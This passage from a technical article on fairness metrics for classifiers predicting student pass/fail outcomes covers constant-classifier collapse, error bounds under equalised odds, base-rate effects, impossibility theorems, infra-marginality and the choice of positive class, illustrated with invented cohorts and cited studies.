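Agarwal's method finds about a third of the failing students with fairly small gaps, but AdaFair scores better on accuracy and on both fairness columns. A check for exactly constant predictions would miss the support vector machine. Its published rates suggest that it flagged five of about 6,240 students, all of them non-white, and that four of those five failed.

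AdaFair did have one large gap, 0.1885 in predictive parity. When a model predicts that everyone in a group will pass, the share of correct predictions equals the group's pass rate. The gap is therefore the difference between the pass rates of white and non-white students in the test set, and it is close to the 0.198 in the full data. On the data from three Indian colleges, AdaFair again had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and no gaps in recall, but its predictive parity gap was only 0.01 because the two sexes had nearly equal base rates. That test set had only 40 students, and the model missed all four with the worse outcome.

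The logistic regression had much larger gaps, but it found some failing students in both groups. Its fail recall was 0.5251 for non-white students and 0.1063 for white students. It also wrongly flagged 9% of the non-white students who passed, compared with 0.45% of the white students who passed. An auditor has good reason to object to both differences, but replacing this model with AdaFair would remove them by reducing fail recall to zero for both groups.

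It is odd that AdaFair produces this outcome, because it was designed to avoid it. In *AdaFair*, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019) warned that a classifier could misclassify the entire rarer class and still have an equalised odds gap near zero. In their experiments on a census dataset where about 6% of people had high incomes, AdaFair and a rival method both reduced the sum of the recall gaps to about 0.02, but recall for the high earners was above 80% with AdaFair and below 20% with the rival.

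The way AdaFair selects its final model may explain the law school result. In the recommended setting, it keeps the number of simple classifiers that minimises the balanced error rate (one minus balanced accuracy) plus the two recall gaps. A constant classifier scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 on this sum. Naive Bayes would score 0.22 + 0.81 = 1.03, and none of the other models in the 2022 evaluation would score below 0.51. A useful model therefore loses to a constant one unless its gaps are small. One of the rules for ending training excludes a balanced error of 0.5, but the final selection does not. This explanation remains uncertain because AdaFair applies the sum only to its own candidates, not to the other models.

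The more recent *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports a similar result. It trains a neural network on Adult, a US census dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With two fairness constraints, accuracy fell to 75.73%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have scored 75.61%, so the network classified only 32 more people correctly out of about 26,000. Its accuracy within each sex was also almost exactly what a constant classifier would get. The paper gives the majority baseline in an appendix and discusses the risk of constant predictions there, so a reader can spot the problem. But it does not show the baseline beside the results, where it presents the model as evidence of the method's practical value.

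### A lower limit on error

Arithmetic partly explains these collapses. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves, in a few lines, a lower limit on the error of any classifier that satisfies equalised odds when the groups' base rates differ.

Let R be pass recall and F fail recall, each the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the predicted pass rate is pR + (1 − p)(1 − F), which can be rewritten as (1 − F) + p(R + F − 1). When one group's rate is subtracted from the other's, the first term cancels:

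gap in predicted pass rate = (difference in base rates) × |R + F − 1|

The quantity R + F − 1 measures how well the classifier separates passing from failing students. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a constant one. If the base rates are fixed and equalised odds still holds, the gap can shrink only if the classifier gets worse at telling passing students from failing ones.

The overall error rate is the share of students who pass times (1 − R), plus the share who fail times (1 − F). If m is the smaller of those two shares, the error is at least m(2 − R − F). Combining the two results gives the limit:

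error ≥ m × (1 − gap in predicted pass rate / difference in base rates)

In the invented cohort, m is 0.32 and the base rates differ by 0.175. The earlier classifier has R + F − 1 = 0.5, so its gap should be 0.175 × 0.5 = 0.0875, which matches the actual gap. The limit on its error is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, and its actual error of 0.196 is above that. A classifier with a pass recall of 1 and a fail recall of 0.5 would have the same gap and reach the limit exactly. The next table shows what happens as an auditor demands a smaller gap.

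| Largest gap allowed in predicted pass rate | Lowest possible error | Highest possible accuracy | Failing students found at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 0 | 100% | 320 |
| 0.0875 | 0.160 | 84.0% | 160 |
| 0.05 | 0.229 | 77.1% | 91 |
| 0.02 | 0.283 | 71.7% | 37 |
| 0 | 0.320 | 68.0% | 0 |

When the gap is zero, no classifier that satisfies equalised odds can be more accurate than the constant classifier. Real audits tolerate small differences, and Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a version of this result for that case. Within each group, R + F − 1 is at most the sum of the gap in predicted pass rate and the larger recall gap, divided by the difference in base rates. If the cohort's auditor allowed 0.02 for each gap, this limit would be 0.04/0.175, or about 0.23, and balanced accuracy could not exceed about 0.61 in either group.

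Class imbalance affects the limit through m. Going from perfect prediction to a constant classifier would lower accuracy by 32 points in the cohort but only 11 in the law school data, so the collapse would be harder to detect from accuracy in the law school data. The limit applies only when the base rates differ and an audit requires both criteria.

### Does treating everyone alike make a classifier fair?

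The constant classifier does treat the groups alike, and its zero gap is a correct measurement of that. Nobody is flagged because of a postal code or a first language. A constant rule may even be the right policy. A college that offered advising to every student would in effect be predicting that everyone will fail, with an accuracy of 32% and no gaps in predicted pass rate or recall. If a missed failing student counts three times as much as a needless flag, the weighted error total for the cohort would be 680 under this rule, compared with 960 for predicting that everyone passes and 452 for the earlier classifier.

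So both good and bad policies can have a zero gap, and the gap doesn't measure how useful the predictions are. The groups can also bear the errors unequally when the gap is zero. If the classifier predicts that everyone will pass, 42.5% of the students in group B fail without a warning, compared with 25% in group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making people worse off. Replacing the law school logistic regression with AdaFair would make failing students in both groups worse off, although passing students would gain by avoiding needless flags. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group must reach. For example, a floor of 0.5 for fail recall would rule out both the constant classifier and the logistic regression, whose fail recall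 for white students is below the floor.

Even stranger rules can satisfy some fairness criteria. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies a generalised form of predictive parity, under which a given prediction must mean the same thing in every group. The paper calls constant classifiers "degenerate" and their usefulness debatable, but shows that the theory can include them. If it does, a classifier that predicts a pass for everyone in group A and a fail for everyone in group B satisfies the criterion, because the groups never receive the same prediction and there is nothing to compare. Few people would call that rule fair, and its statistical parity gap is 1, the largest possible.

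### Would a published audit reveal the problem?

*Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Opoku, Pei and Xing, 2025) used 25,690 OULAD records and counted withdrawals as fails, which gave 14,651 passes and 11,039 fails. Predicting a pass for every student would therefore have been 57% accurate. Before any adjustment for fairness, the paper's logistic regression had an accuracy of 75%, a pass recall of 0.79 and a fail recall of 0.70. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had recalls of 0.76 and 0.72. Because the paper reports recall for each class, readers can see that neither model predicts the same outcome for every student.

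Opoku and colleagues tried four methods of reducing bias, but reported less about the adjusted models than about the unadjusted ones. They compared groups by sex, age, disability and the deprivation of their home area. Their charts show pass recall for each group, and balanced accuracy against the gap in pass recall. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would still be detectable, because its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Most of the adjusted models scored about 0.78. This is slightly puzzling, because the unadjusted recalls of 0.79 and 0.70 average only 0.745, and the paper does not explain the improvement.

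The charts would be much less likely to expose a model that gave every student in one small group the same prediction. About 10% of the students had a disability. Suppose the unadjusted logistic regression had predicted a pass for all of them, and that they failed at the same rate as everyone else. Overall balanced accuracy would fall only from about 0.745 to 0.72. The model would miss every disabled student who failed, but pass recall for disabled students would rise to 1, so the chart would show a gap that seemed to favour them.

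The same ambiguity affects one of the paper's findings. Before adjustment, pass recall was higher for women than for men, which Opoku and colleagues interpret as the model predicting better for women. It could also mean that the model predicted a pass more readily for women, in which case it may have missed more of the women who failed. Fail recall for each sex would distinguish the two explanations and address the study's stated aim of identifying at-risk students equally well in every group.

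## Which group measures change when pass rates differ between groups?

In the invented cohort, the classifier has the same pass recall (0.90) and fail recall (0.60) in both groups. Most other measures still differ, but only because the base rate is 0.75 in group A and 0.575 in group B.

Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind your prevalence!* that the number of cases, the base rate and the two recalls fully determine a confusion matrix, so any measure computed from the matrix can be rewritten in those terms. Let p be a group's base rate, R its pass recall, F its fail recall and q its predicted pass rate. As shares of the group, the four cells are a = pR, b = p(1 − R), c = (1 − p)(1 − F) and d = (1 − p)F. Group size cancels out of every measure below.

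| Measure | In terms of p, R and F | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass recall | R | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fail recall | F | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | (R + F)/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | pR + (1 − p)F | 0.825 | 0.7725 |
| Predicted pass rate (q) | pR + (1 − p)(1 − F) | 0.775 | 0.6875 |
| Pass precision | pR/q | 0.871 | 0.753 |
| Fail precision | (1 − p)F/(1 − q) | 0.667 | 0.816 |
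| F1 for pass | 2pR/(p + q) | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| F1 for fail | 2(1 − p)F/(2 − p − q) | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| Needless flags per missed fail | p(1 − R)/[(1 − p)(1 − F)] | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (R + F − 1) × √[p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))] | 0.518 | 0.533 |

Only the top three formulas do not contain the pass rate, p. The other measures differ between the groups, but not all in the same direction. Group B has lower accuracy, pass precision and F1 for pass, but higher fail precision, F1 for fail and Matthews coefficient. An auditor who chose one of these measures could therefore report a disadvantage for either group, even though students with the same outcome are equally likely to be misclassified in both.

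### Accuracy and the predicted pass rate

Accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by the shares of students who pass and fail. The formula rearranges to F + p(R − F). *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same expression for diagnostic tests and notes three cases. Accuracy rises with the base rate if R is larger than F, falls if F is larger, and stays constant if they are equal. When two groups have the same recalls, it follows that

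gap in accuracy = (difference in base rates) × (R − F)

which for the cohort is 0.175 × 0.30 = 0.0525. If the classifier had instead found 60% of the passes and 90% of the fails, group B would have had the higher accuracy, by the same 5.25 points.

When a classifier satisfies equalised odds, the gap in predicted pass rate between groups is the difference in their base rates times R + F − 1, as in the lower limit on error. If the classifier is imperfect, the predicted gap is therefore smaller than the real one, here by half.

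In real audits, recalls usually differ between groups as well, and the same formulas help separate their effect from that of the base rates. The Ontario college's model predicted success for international students at a rate 15.2 percentage points higher than for domestic students. If international students had had the domestic base rate of about 0.66 but kept their own recalls, the gap would have been about 5 points. If domestic students had instead had the international base rate of about 0.85, it would have been about 6 points. With these changes, the accuracy gap falls from about 9 points, calculated with the same formulas, to between 3 and 5. The split depends on which group's base rate the auditor uses for both, but either way the difference in base rates accounts for more than half of the gap in predicted success.

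The slip in the worked example by Le Quy and colleagues shows how easily predicted and actual pass rates are confused. They use the men's actual pass rate instead of the predicted one, so they print a gap of 0.0322 instead of 0.0137. The classifier made four false passes and four false fails among the women, so their predicted rate equals their actual rate. The printed figure is therefore the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have.

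### How reliable is a prediction in each group?

Precision depends on the base rate through Bayes's rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a predicted pass is right = pass odds × R/(1 − F)

The second factor describes the classifier and is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 in both groups. Group A has pass odds of 3, so the odds that a predicted pass is right are 6.75 to 1, a precision of 0.871. Group B has pass odds of 1.35, which gives odds of 3.04 to 1 and a precision of 0.753. The odds that a predicted fail is right are the ratio of fails to passes multiplied by F/(1 − R), which is 6. This gives odds of 2 to 1 in A and 4.43 to 1 in B, or precisions of 0.667 and 0.816.

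In group A, one flag in three goes to a student who passes, compared with fewer than one in five in group B. Flags are more reliable in B only because more of its students fail, though an adviser might conclude that the model predicts better for that group.

Class imbalance makes the effect stronger for the rarer class. Suppose a classifier with these recalls predicted the bar exam results of the law students, whose pass odds are 11.7 for white students and 2.6 for non-white students. Pass precision would be fairly similar, at 0.96 for white students and 0.85 for non-white students, but fail precision would be 0.34 and 0.70. About two out of three fail predictions for white students would therefore be wrong.

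### Balanced accuracy or the Matthews coefficient?

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes when both are coded as 0 and 1. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when predictions are unrelated to outcomes. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on medical imaging, favours it for imbalanced data because it is high only when the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also favour it in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

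The Matthews coefficient, though, is like accuracy in that it can differ between groups just because their base rates differ. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) held the two recalls fixed and varied the share of positive cases (the base rate). The Matthews coefficient was lower when the base rate was very small or very large, F1 rose with the base rate, and balanced accuracy did not change. With the recalls of the invented classifier, the coefficient peaks at a base rate of about 0.62 and drops to 0.33 at 0.95. At the law school base rates, the coefficient would be lower for white students than for non-white students (0.39 and 0.53), while accuracy would be higher (0.88 and 0.82).

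Guesné and colleagues give a made-up chemistry example in which this dependence makes worse results look better. They compare one model's results on two test sets, with positive shares of 0.6 and 0.9. Both recalls are lower on the second set, but accuracy, positive precision and the Matthews coefficient are all higher. Guesné and colleagues propose calculating the coefficient as if half the cases were positive. The formula then becomes (R + F − 1)/√[1 − (R − F)²], which gives 0.524 in both groups of the cohort.

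The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone relying on predictions within one group needs to know their precision, which the Matthews coefficient reflects but balanced accuracy does not. An auditor comparing how well the classifier separates passing from failing students in two groups needs a measure that does not change merely because one group passes more often. Balanced accuracy is better for this comparison, provided the auditor also checks recall for each class, since averaging the two recalls can hide opposite gaps between the groups.

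Developers often use one language model as a "judge" that labels another model's answers, for instance as passing or failing a task, and then compare models by the share of answers with a given label. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing the judge by its balanced accuracy. If a model's true pass share is x, the judge's labels give a pass share of Rx + (1 − F)(1 − x), the formula for the predicted pass rate. The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by R + F − 1, which is called Youden's J. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

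In one case from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the answers break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of these and clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

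The argument is sound but incomplete, because J reflects the size of the difference a judge reports between models but not how much that difference varies by chance. In Collot and colleagues' other case, judge A flags 25% of violations and passes 97.5% of acceptable answers, while judge B flags 20% of violations and passes all acceptable answers. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A (0.61 against 0.60). Yet if two models break the rule in 20% and 30% of their answers, A would flag 7% and 9.25% of those answers, and B would flag 4% and 6%. B's difference is slightly smaller but varies less by chance, so A would need about 24% more answers to establish the difference with equal confidence. Collot and colleagues also assume that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which is false if it marks answers from related models more leniently.

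### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The odds formula for precision also proves the best-known impossibility result in the field. Chouldechova writes it in a rearranged form, which in the terms used here is

1 − F = pass odds × (1 − pass precision)/pass precision × R

Suppose two groups have the same pass recall, fail recall and pass precision. Everything in the equation except the pass odds is then the same for both, so the pass odds must be the same too. Groups with different base rates have different pass odds, so at least one of the three measures must differ between them.

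In the cohort, the recalls are equal across groups and pass precision differs. For pass precision to be 0.871 in both groups, with pass recall still at 0.90, fail recall in B would have to be 0.82. The classifier could then miss only about 31 of B's failing students instead of 68, while missing 40% of A's. In the COMPAS data, where reoffending is the positive class, base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants give odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Equal precision and equal recall would therefore make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because the tool also had a higher recall for them. Chouldechova concludes that no choice of cutoff can remove the imbalance in error rates while predictive parity holds.

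*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the result with two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The second exception is slightly too strict. If a classifier never predicts a pass for a student who fails, F and pass precision are both 1 in every group, whatever the pass odds. The classifier could still wrongly predict a fail for 10% of the passing students, and its fail precision would then be 0.77 in A and 0.88 in B. A classifier has to be perfect (or always wrong) only if the audit requires equal precision for both predictions as well as equal recalls.

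Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a companion result for scores. They require a score to be calibrated in each group, meaning that among students with a score of 0.7, 70% pass. They also require passing students to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise failing students. A short calculation shows the conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If passing students average y and failing students average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, and so

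x = pass odds × (1 − y)

With pass odds of 3 in A and 1.35 in B, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score would also satisfy all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

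When base rates differ, statistical parity and equalised odds also conflict, except when R + F − 1 is zero. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the exception with 8,000 invented mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay on time. In both groups, the classifier selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't, so it satisfies both criteria. Unlike a constant classifier's, its predictions vary from person to person, but they carry no information about who will repay. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on statistical parity, which many legal frameworks use.

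*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) combines these results. If base rates differ between groups and the predictor is neither perfect nor trivial, equalizing any one of three measures (predicted rates, both recalls or both precisions) guarantees that the other two differ.

The impossibility results rule out only some combinations of criteria. In *Maximal fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) looked for the combinations that remain possible. They took seven criteria, each of which equates a single quantity between groups, and counted a combination as possible only if it left the classifier real freedom over a range of base rates. Every pair met this test, as did some sets of three. They found 12 combinations to which no further criterion could be added, seven pairs and five sets of three. An auditor can therefore require equal pass recall and equal pass precision, for example, if fail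 recall may differ between groups. Defrance and De Bie leave open whether such a combination is worth having.

### Do the gaps add up to a fixed total?

The impossibility results show that some gap must exist but not how large it must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for the size. For a binary classifier, a weighted sum of the gaps in precision and recall equals a total that they call the unfairness budget:

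budget = (mean squared error) × (A's share of all passes − A's share of all fails)

The error in this equation is the mean squared difference between each prediction, treated as a probability of passing, and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It differs from the ordinary error rate. Of the cohort's 740 predicted passes, 612 are right, so each counts as a 0.827 chance of passing. Of the 260 predicted fails, 68 pass, so each counts as a 0.262 chance. The resulting error is 0.156. Group A makes up 66.2% of the passes and 46.9% of the fails, a difference of 19.3 percentage points, so the budget is 0.156 × 0.193 = 0.0301.

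On the other side of the equation, each gap is weighted more heavily when it involves many students and both groups are well represented among them. The gap in pass precision contributes 0.0204 and the gap in the share of predicted fails who pass contributes 0.0097, which together make up the 0.0301. The recall gaps are zero, so they contribute nothing.

The budget, which is the weighted sum of the gaps, is fixed only for a given squared error and a given set of students. A college that adjusts its classifier without changing that error can move the gaps from one measure to another but cannot reduce the budget. If the adjustment makes predictions worse, the budget grows. In the extreme case of a classifier that predicts a pass for everyone, the squared error is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 and the budget is 0.042, about 40% more than the original classifier's. The gaps in recall and predicted pass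 rate are all zero, and the whole budget comes from the gap in pass precision.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the version of the equation for scores on COMPAS and three other datasets. Giving the models more information lowered the error and the total, as the equation requires. Methods meant to make COMPAS predictions fairer tended to reduce one gap, enlarge another and raise the total. Elzayn and Goldin infer that accuracy and fairness are more complementary than conflicting.

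That inference needs care because the sum adds signed terms, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, in the variation on the cohort where each group has 340 passes and 160 fails, a classifier could be perfect for A and predict that everyone in B will pass. It would find all of A's failing students and none of B's. The gap in pass precision would contribute 0.065 and the gap in fail recall −0.065, for a total of zero. The budget is zero for any classifier when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin present such offsets as a mathematical consequence and do not claim that they are ethically acceptable. The equation helps trace which measure a gap moved to after an adjustment, but "total unfairness" is a misleading name for a number that can be zero in a case like this.

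### Do the recalls really stay the same?

Recall and balanced accuracy are independent of the base rate only if scores among students who pass, and among students who fail, keep the same distribution when the base rate changes. For example, if group B gained 100 failing students who resembled its present ones, the classifier would still find about 60% of B's fails. Authors often describe both measures as independent of the base rate because the formulas for recall don't contain it.

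The shares of passing and failing students that a classifier identifies correctly can both change with a group's pass rate, because a pass is a cut on a continuous mark. If a group has a lower pass rate because its marks are lower across the board, a larger share of its passing students are just above the pass mark, where prediction is hardest, and a larger share of its failing students are far below it. Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease that people have when a bodily measurement exceeds a threshold, and a test that estimates the measurement imperfectly. When they lowered everyone's measurements, the disease became rarer, and the test detected a smaller share of the people who had it and cleared a larger share of those who didn't. Each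 share varied by about 30% over the range they tried.

The share of ill people a test finds also depends on the shape of the distribution of measurements. When 20% of people were ill, the test found 85% of them if the measurements formed a single hump, and 98% if the sick and the healthy formed separate humps. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of real tests. About a third of the meta-analyses showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and the test's error rates.

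The same thing happens when a classifier applies one threshold to groups whose chances of passing are distributed differently. Suppose a second model gives each student in the cohort one of three scores, and in both groups each score equals the pass rate of the students who receive it.

| Score | Group A, students (pass/fail) | Group B, students (pass/fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 420 (378/42) | 140 (126/14) |
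| 0.6 | 90 (54/36) | 130 (78/52) |
| 0.2 | 90 (18/72) | 130 (26/104) |

The college uses a threshold of 0.75 for everyone, which fits its view that missing a failing student is three times as bad as needlessly flagging a passing one. Precision is the same in both groups, at 0.90 for passes and 0.60 for fails. But pass recall is 0.84 in A and 0.55 in B, and fail recall is 0.72 in A and 0.92 in B. An auditor would find that the college needlessly flagged 45% of B's passing students and 16% of A's, even though it applied the same threshold to both groups.

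Recall and precision can differ between groups even when a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Decisions about people near the threshold reveal the standard, but recall and precision also count people far from it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example with police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will succeed in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to both groups, but the lower success rate for black drivers could be mistaken for evidence that they were searched on weaker suspicion.

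Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with identical search and success rates. The police apply a lower threshold for searching the first group in one situation and the second group in the other. So the usual statistics cannot always be used to tell even which group is discriminated against.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use infra-marginality to argue against judging classifiers by equal error rates. When groups have different distributions of risk, they argue, a gap in error rates reflects those distributions more than the quality of the decisions. In the COMPAS data, a risk model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, even though the false positive rates were very different. The probability that it scored a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.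 Corbett-Davies and Goel could make the false positive rates equal by discarding information about black defendants, but only after that probability had dropped to 0.57 for black defendants, barely better than chance.

Giving the groups different thresholds narrows the gap less wastefully. In the three-score example, lowering B's threshold to 0.5 raises its pass recall to 0.89, close to A's 0.84. This takes 130 students off the advisers' list, of whom 78 will pass and 52 will fail. Under the college's weighting, missing the 52 students adds 156 to the error total, while avoiding the 78 needless flags subtracts 78. Students with a 60% chance of passing would also now get help in A but not in B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a similar adjustment in a simulation of 20,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base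 rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Giving the other group a separate threshold of 0.30 made both error rates roughly equal, at about 27%.

Several gaps in real audits fit this pattern. International students at the Ontario college had the higher base rate, the higher pass recall and the lower fail recall. So did white law students under the logistic regression. A single threshold applied to groups with different distributions could have produced both results, so neither gap alone proves a double standard.

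But the argument assumes that the scores are sound and that the recorded outcomes mean the same thing in both groups. A model can be calibrated and still discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with the example of a bank that scores applicants only by their postal code. In the cohort, a model that ignored everything about B's students except their group would score them all at 0.575. That score is calibrated, since 57.5% of them pass, but at a threshold of 0.75 it would put all 400 on the advisers' list. Pass recall in B would be zero, and the gap between the groups would reflect a fault in the model. A confusion matrix cannot show whether a gap comes from such a fault or from the difference in pass rates. Either way, students in B who are going to pass are needlessly flagged more often than those in A.

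## Should pass or fail be the positive class?

Switching the positive class from pass to fail leaves the students, the predictions and some measures unchanged. Other measures change so much that a different group looks worse served, or a classifier no longer meets a fairness limit it met before.

### What a label swap changes

Swapping the labels exchanges cell a of the confusion matrix (passes predicted to pass) with cell d (fails predicted to fail), and cell b with cell c. A measure keeps its value only if its formula gives the same result after both exchanges. Accuracy, (a + d)/n, stays the same, but pass recall, a/(a + b), becomes d/(c + d), which is fail recall.

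| Measure | Effect of swapping pass and fail |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Matthews coefficient | None |
| Area under the ROC curve, ABROCA | None, if the scores also switch from the chance of passing to the chance of failing |
| Difference in predicted rates (statistical parity) | Same size, opposite sign |
| Equalised odds, as the sum or the larger of the two recall gaps | None |
| Recall, precision, F1 | Each becomes the same measure for the other class |
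| Equal opportunity | Compares fail recall instead of pass recall |
| Predictive parity | Compares fail precision instead of pass precision |
| Ratios of predicted rates, recalls or errors | Usually change |

The guide to Fairlearn demonstrates the library on 18 made-up cases in three groups, 12 with the true label 1 and six with the true label 0. Fairlearn treats label 1 as positive, so the result depends on which outcome is coded as 1. The guide reports a difference of 0.25 between the highest and lowest selection rates and a ratio of 0.67. Treating label 0 as positive leaves the difference at 0.25 but lowers the ratio to 0.50. The equal opportunity gap rises from 0.20 to 1.00, because the predictions are right for the only 0 in one group and wrong for both 0s in another. The equalised odds difference is 1.00 under either coding, because it takes the larger of the gaps for the two labels.

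The hospital example from Smith and colleagues, which uses data from real patients, has the same problem. The model predicted death for 17% of women and 8% of men. With death as the positive class, the package reports a ratio of 2.12 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.04). The ratio for predicted survival is 0.83/0.92, or 0.90, which sounds like a minor difference.

In that example, the choice of positive class also determines which sex has the higher precision. Predictions of death were right more often for men (66%) than for women (62%), while predictions of survival were right more often for women (92%) than for men (90%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The equal opportunity gap is better evidence of a difference between the sexes, but it also depends on the positive class. It is 0.24 for patients who died and 0.05 for those who survived.

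### F1 can reverse the order of the groups

In the invented cohort, recall for pass is the same in both groups, and so is recall for fail. Yet the classifier seems to perform worse for group B when measured by F1 for pass (0.885 in A and 0.820 in B), and worse for group A when measured by F1 for fail (0.632 in A and 0.692 in B).

The reversal happens because F1 compares the correct predictions for one class with all the errors, and the errors are the same whichever class is positive. Group A has 105 errors, 405 correct passes and 90 correct fails. Group B has 91 errors, 207 correct passes and 102 correct fails. A therefore has far more correct passes per error than B, but fewer correct fails per error.

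The choice of positive class also affects how well F1 distinguishes a useful classifier from a useless one. Over the whole cohort, the classifier has an F1 of 0.862 for pass and 0.662 for fail. Predicting a pass for everyone would score 0.810 for pass and 0 for fail. With pass as the positive class, F1 would differ by only about 0.05 between a classifier that finds 192 failing students and one that finds none.

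Averaging the F1 scores for pass and fail, with or without weighting, gives the same result whichever class is positive. The simple average is 0.758 in A and 0.756 in B, so the groups look almost identical. Weighting each score by the number of students in its class gives 0.822 and 0.765, so B looks worse again. The weighting restores the influence of the base rates, because A has a larger share of passes and passes have the higher F1.

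### Equal opportunity for passes can hide missed fails

Suppose the classifier's fail recall in group B drops from 0.60 to 0.40 and everything else stays the same. It now finds 68 of B's 170 failing students and misses 102, 34 more than before. With pass as the positive class, equal opportunity still holds, because pass recall is 0.90 in both groups. With fail as the positive class, the recall gap between the groups is 0.20.

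| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fail recall | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Predicted pass rate | 0.775 | 0.7725 | 0.0025 |
| Pass precision | 0.871 | 0.670 | 0.201 |
| Fail precision | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.081 |

Statistical parity does not reveal the problem either. The original classifier has a gap of 0.0875 in predicted pass rate. The worse one has almost no gap, because it misses more of B's failing students, which raises B's predicted pass rate nearly to A's. An audit that used only statistical parity and equal opportunity for passes would therefore rate the change as an improvement.

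Checking predictive parity for passes would detect it, with a gap of 0.20. But the original classifier already had a gap of 0.118 on that measure, entirely because of the base rates, so an auditor would have to work out how much of the new gap came from the lower fail recall. Comparing fail recall directly is simpler. The gap in fail precision still runs in the opposite direction, with flags more reliable in B.

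### A ratio of passes and a ratio of fails

Some audits divide the lowest predicted rate by the highest and accept a ratio of 0.8 or more, a limit taken from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. The original classifier predicts a pass for 77.5% of group A and 68.75% of group B, a ratio of 0.887, which is above the limit. It predicts a fail for 22.5% and 31.25%, a ratio of 0.72, which is below it. The difference is 8.75 percentage points in both cases.

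The Ontario college's model would get a similarly mixed result. It predicted that 70.4% of domestic students and 85.6% of international students would be successful, a ratio of 0.82. It predicted that the other 29.6% and 14.4% would be unsuccessful, a ratio of 0.49. The college could use the same predictions to report that its model met the four-fifths threshold or that it missed the threshold by a wide margin.

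With two groups, the prediction with the lower unweighted average rate always has the lower ratio, because the same difference in percentage points is a larger fraction of a small rate than of a large one. If a classifier predicts a pass for 90% of one group, the threshold allows a predicted pass rate as low as 72% in the other, a difference of 18 points. If the audit counts fails instead, that group's 10% fail rate allows at most 12.5% in the other, a difference of 2.5 points. When classes are imbalanced, the test is therefore more lenient if the audit counts the common outcome.

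In *Fairness in Learning Analytics*, Riazy, Simbeck and Schreck divide one group's positive prediction rate by the other's and require both the result and its inverse to be at least 0.8. Whether a classifier passes this test doesn't depend on which group's rate is the numerator, but it still depends on whether pass or fail is the positive class.

Riazy and colleagues predicted course results in the Open University dataset (OULAD) and compared students with and without a declared disability. The ratio of actual pass rates in their test data was 0.77, so even a perfect classifier would have missed the threshold. The ratios of predicted pass rates ranged from 0.67 for naive Bayes to 0.87 for a method designed to remove prejudice.

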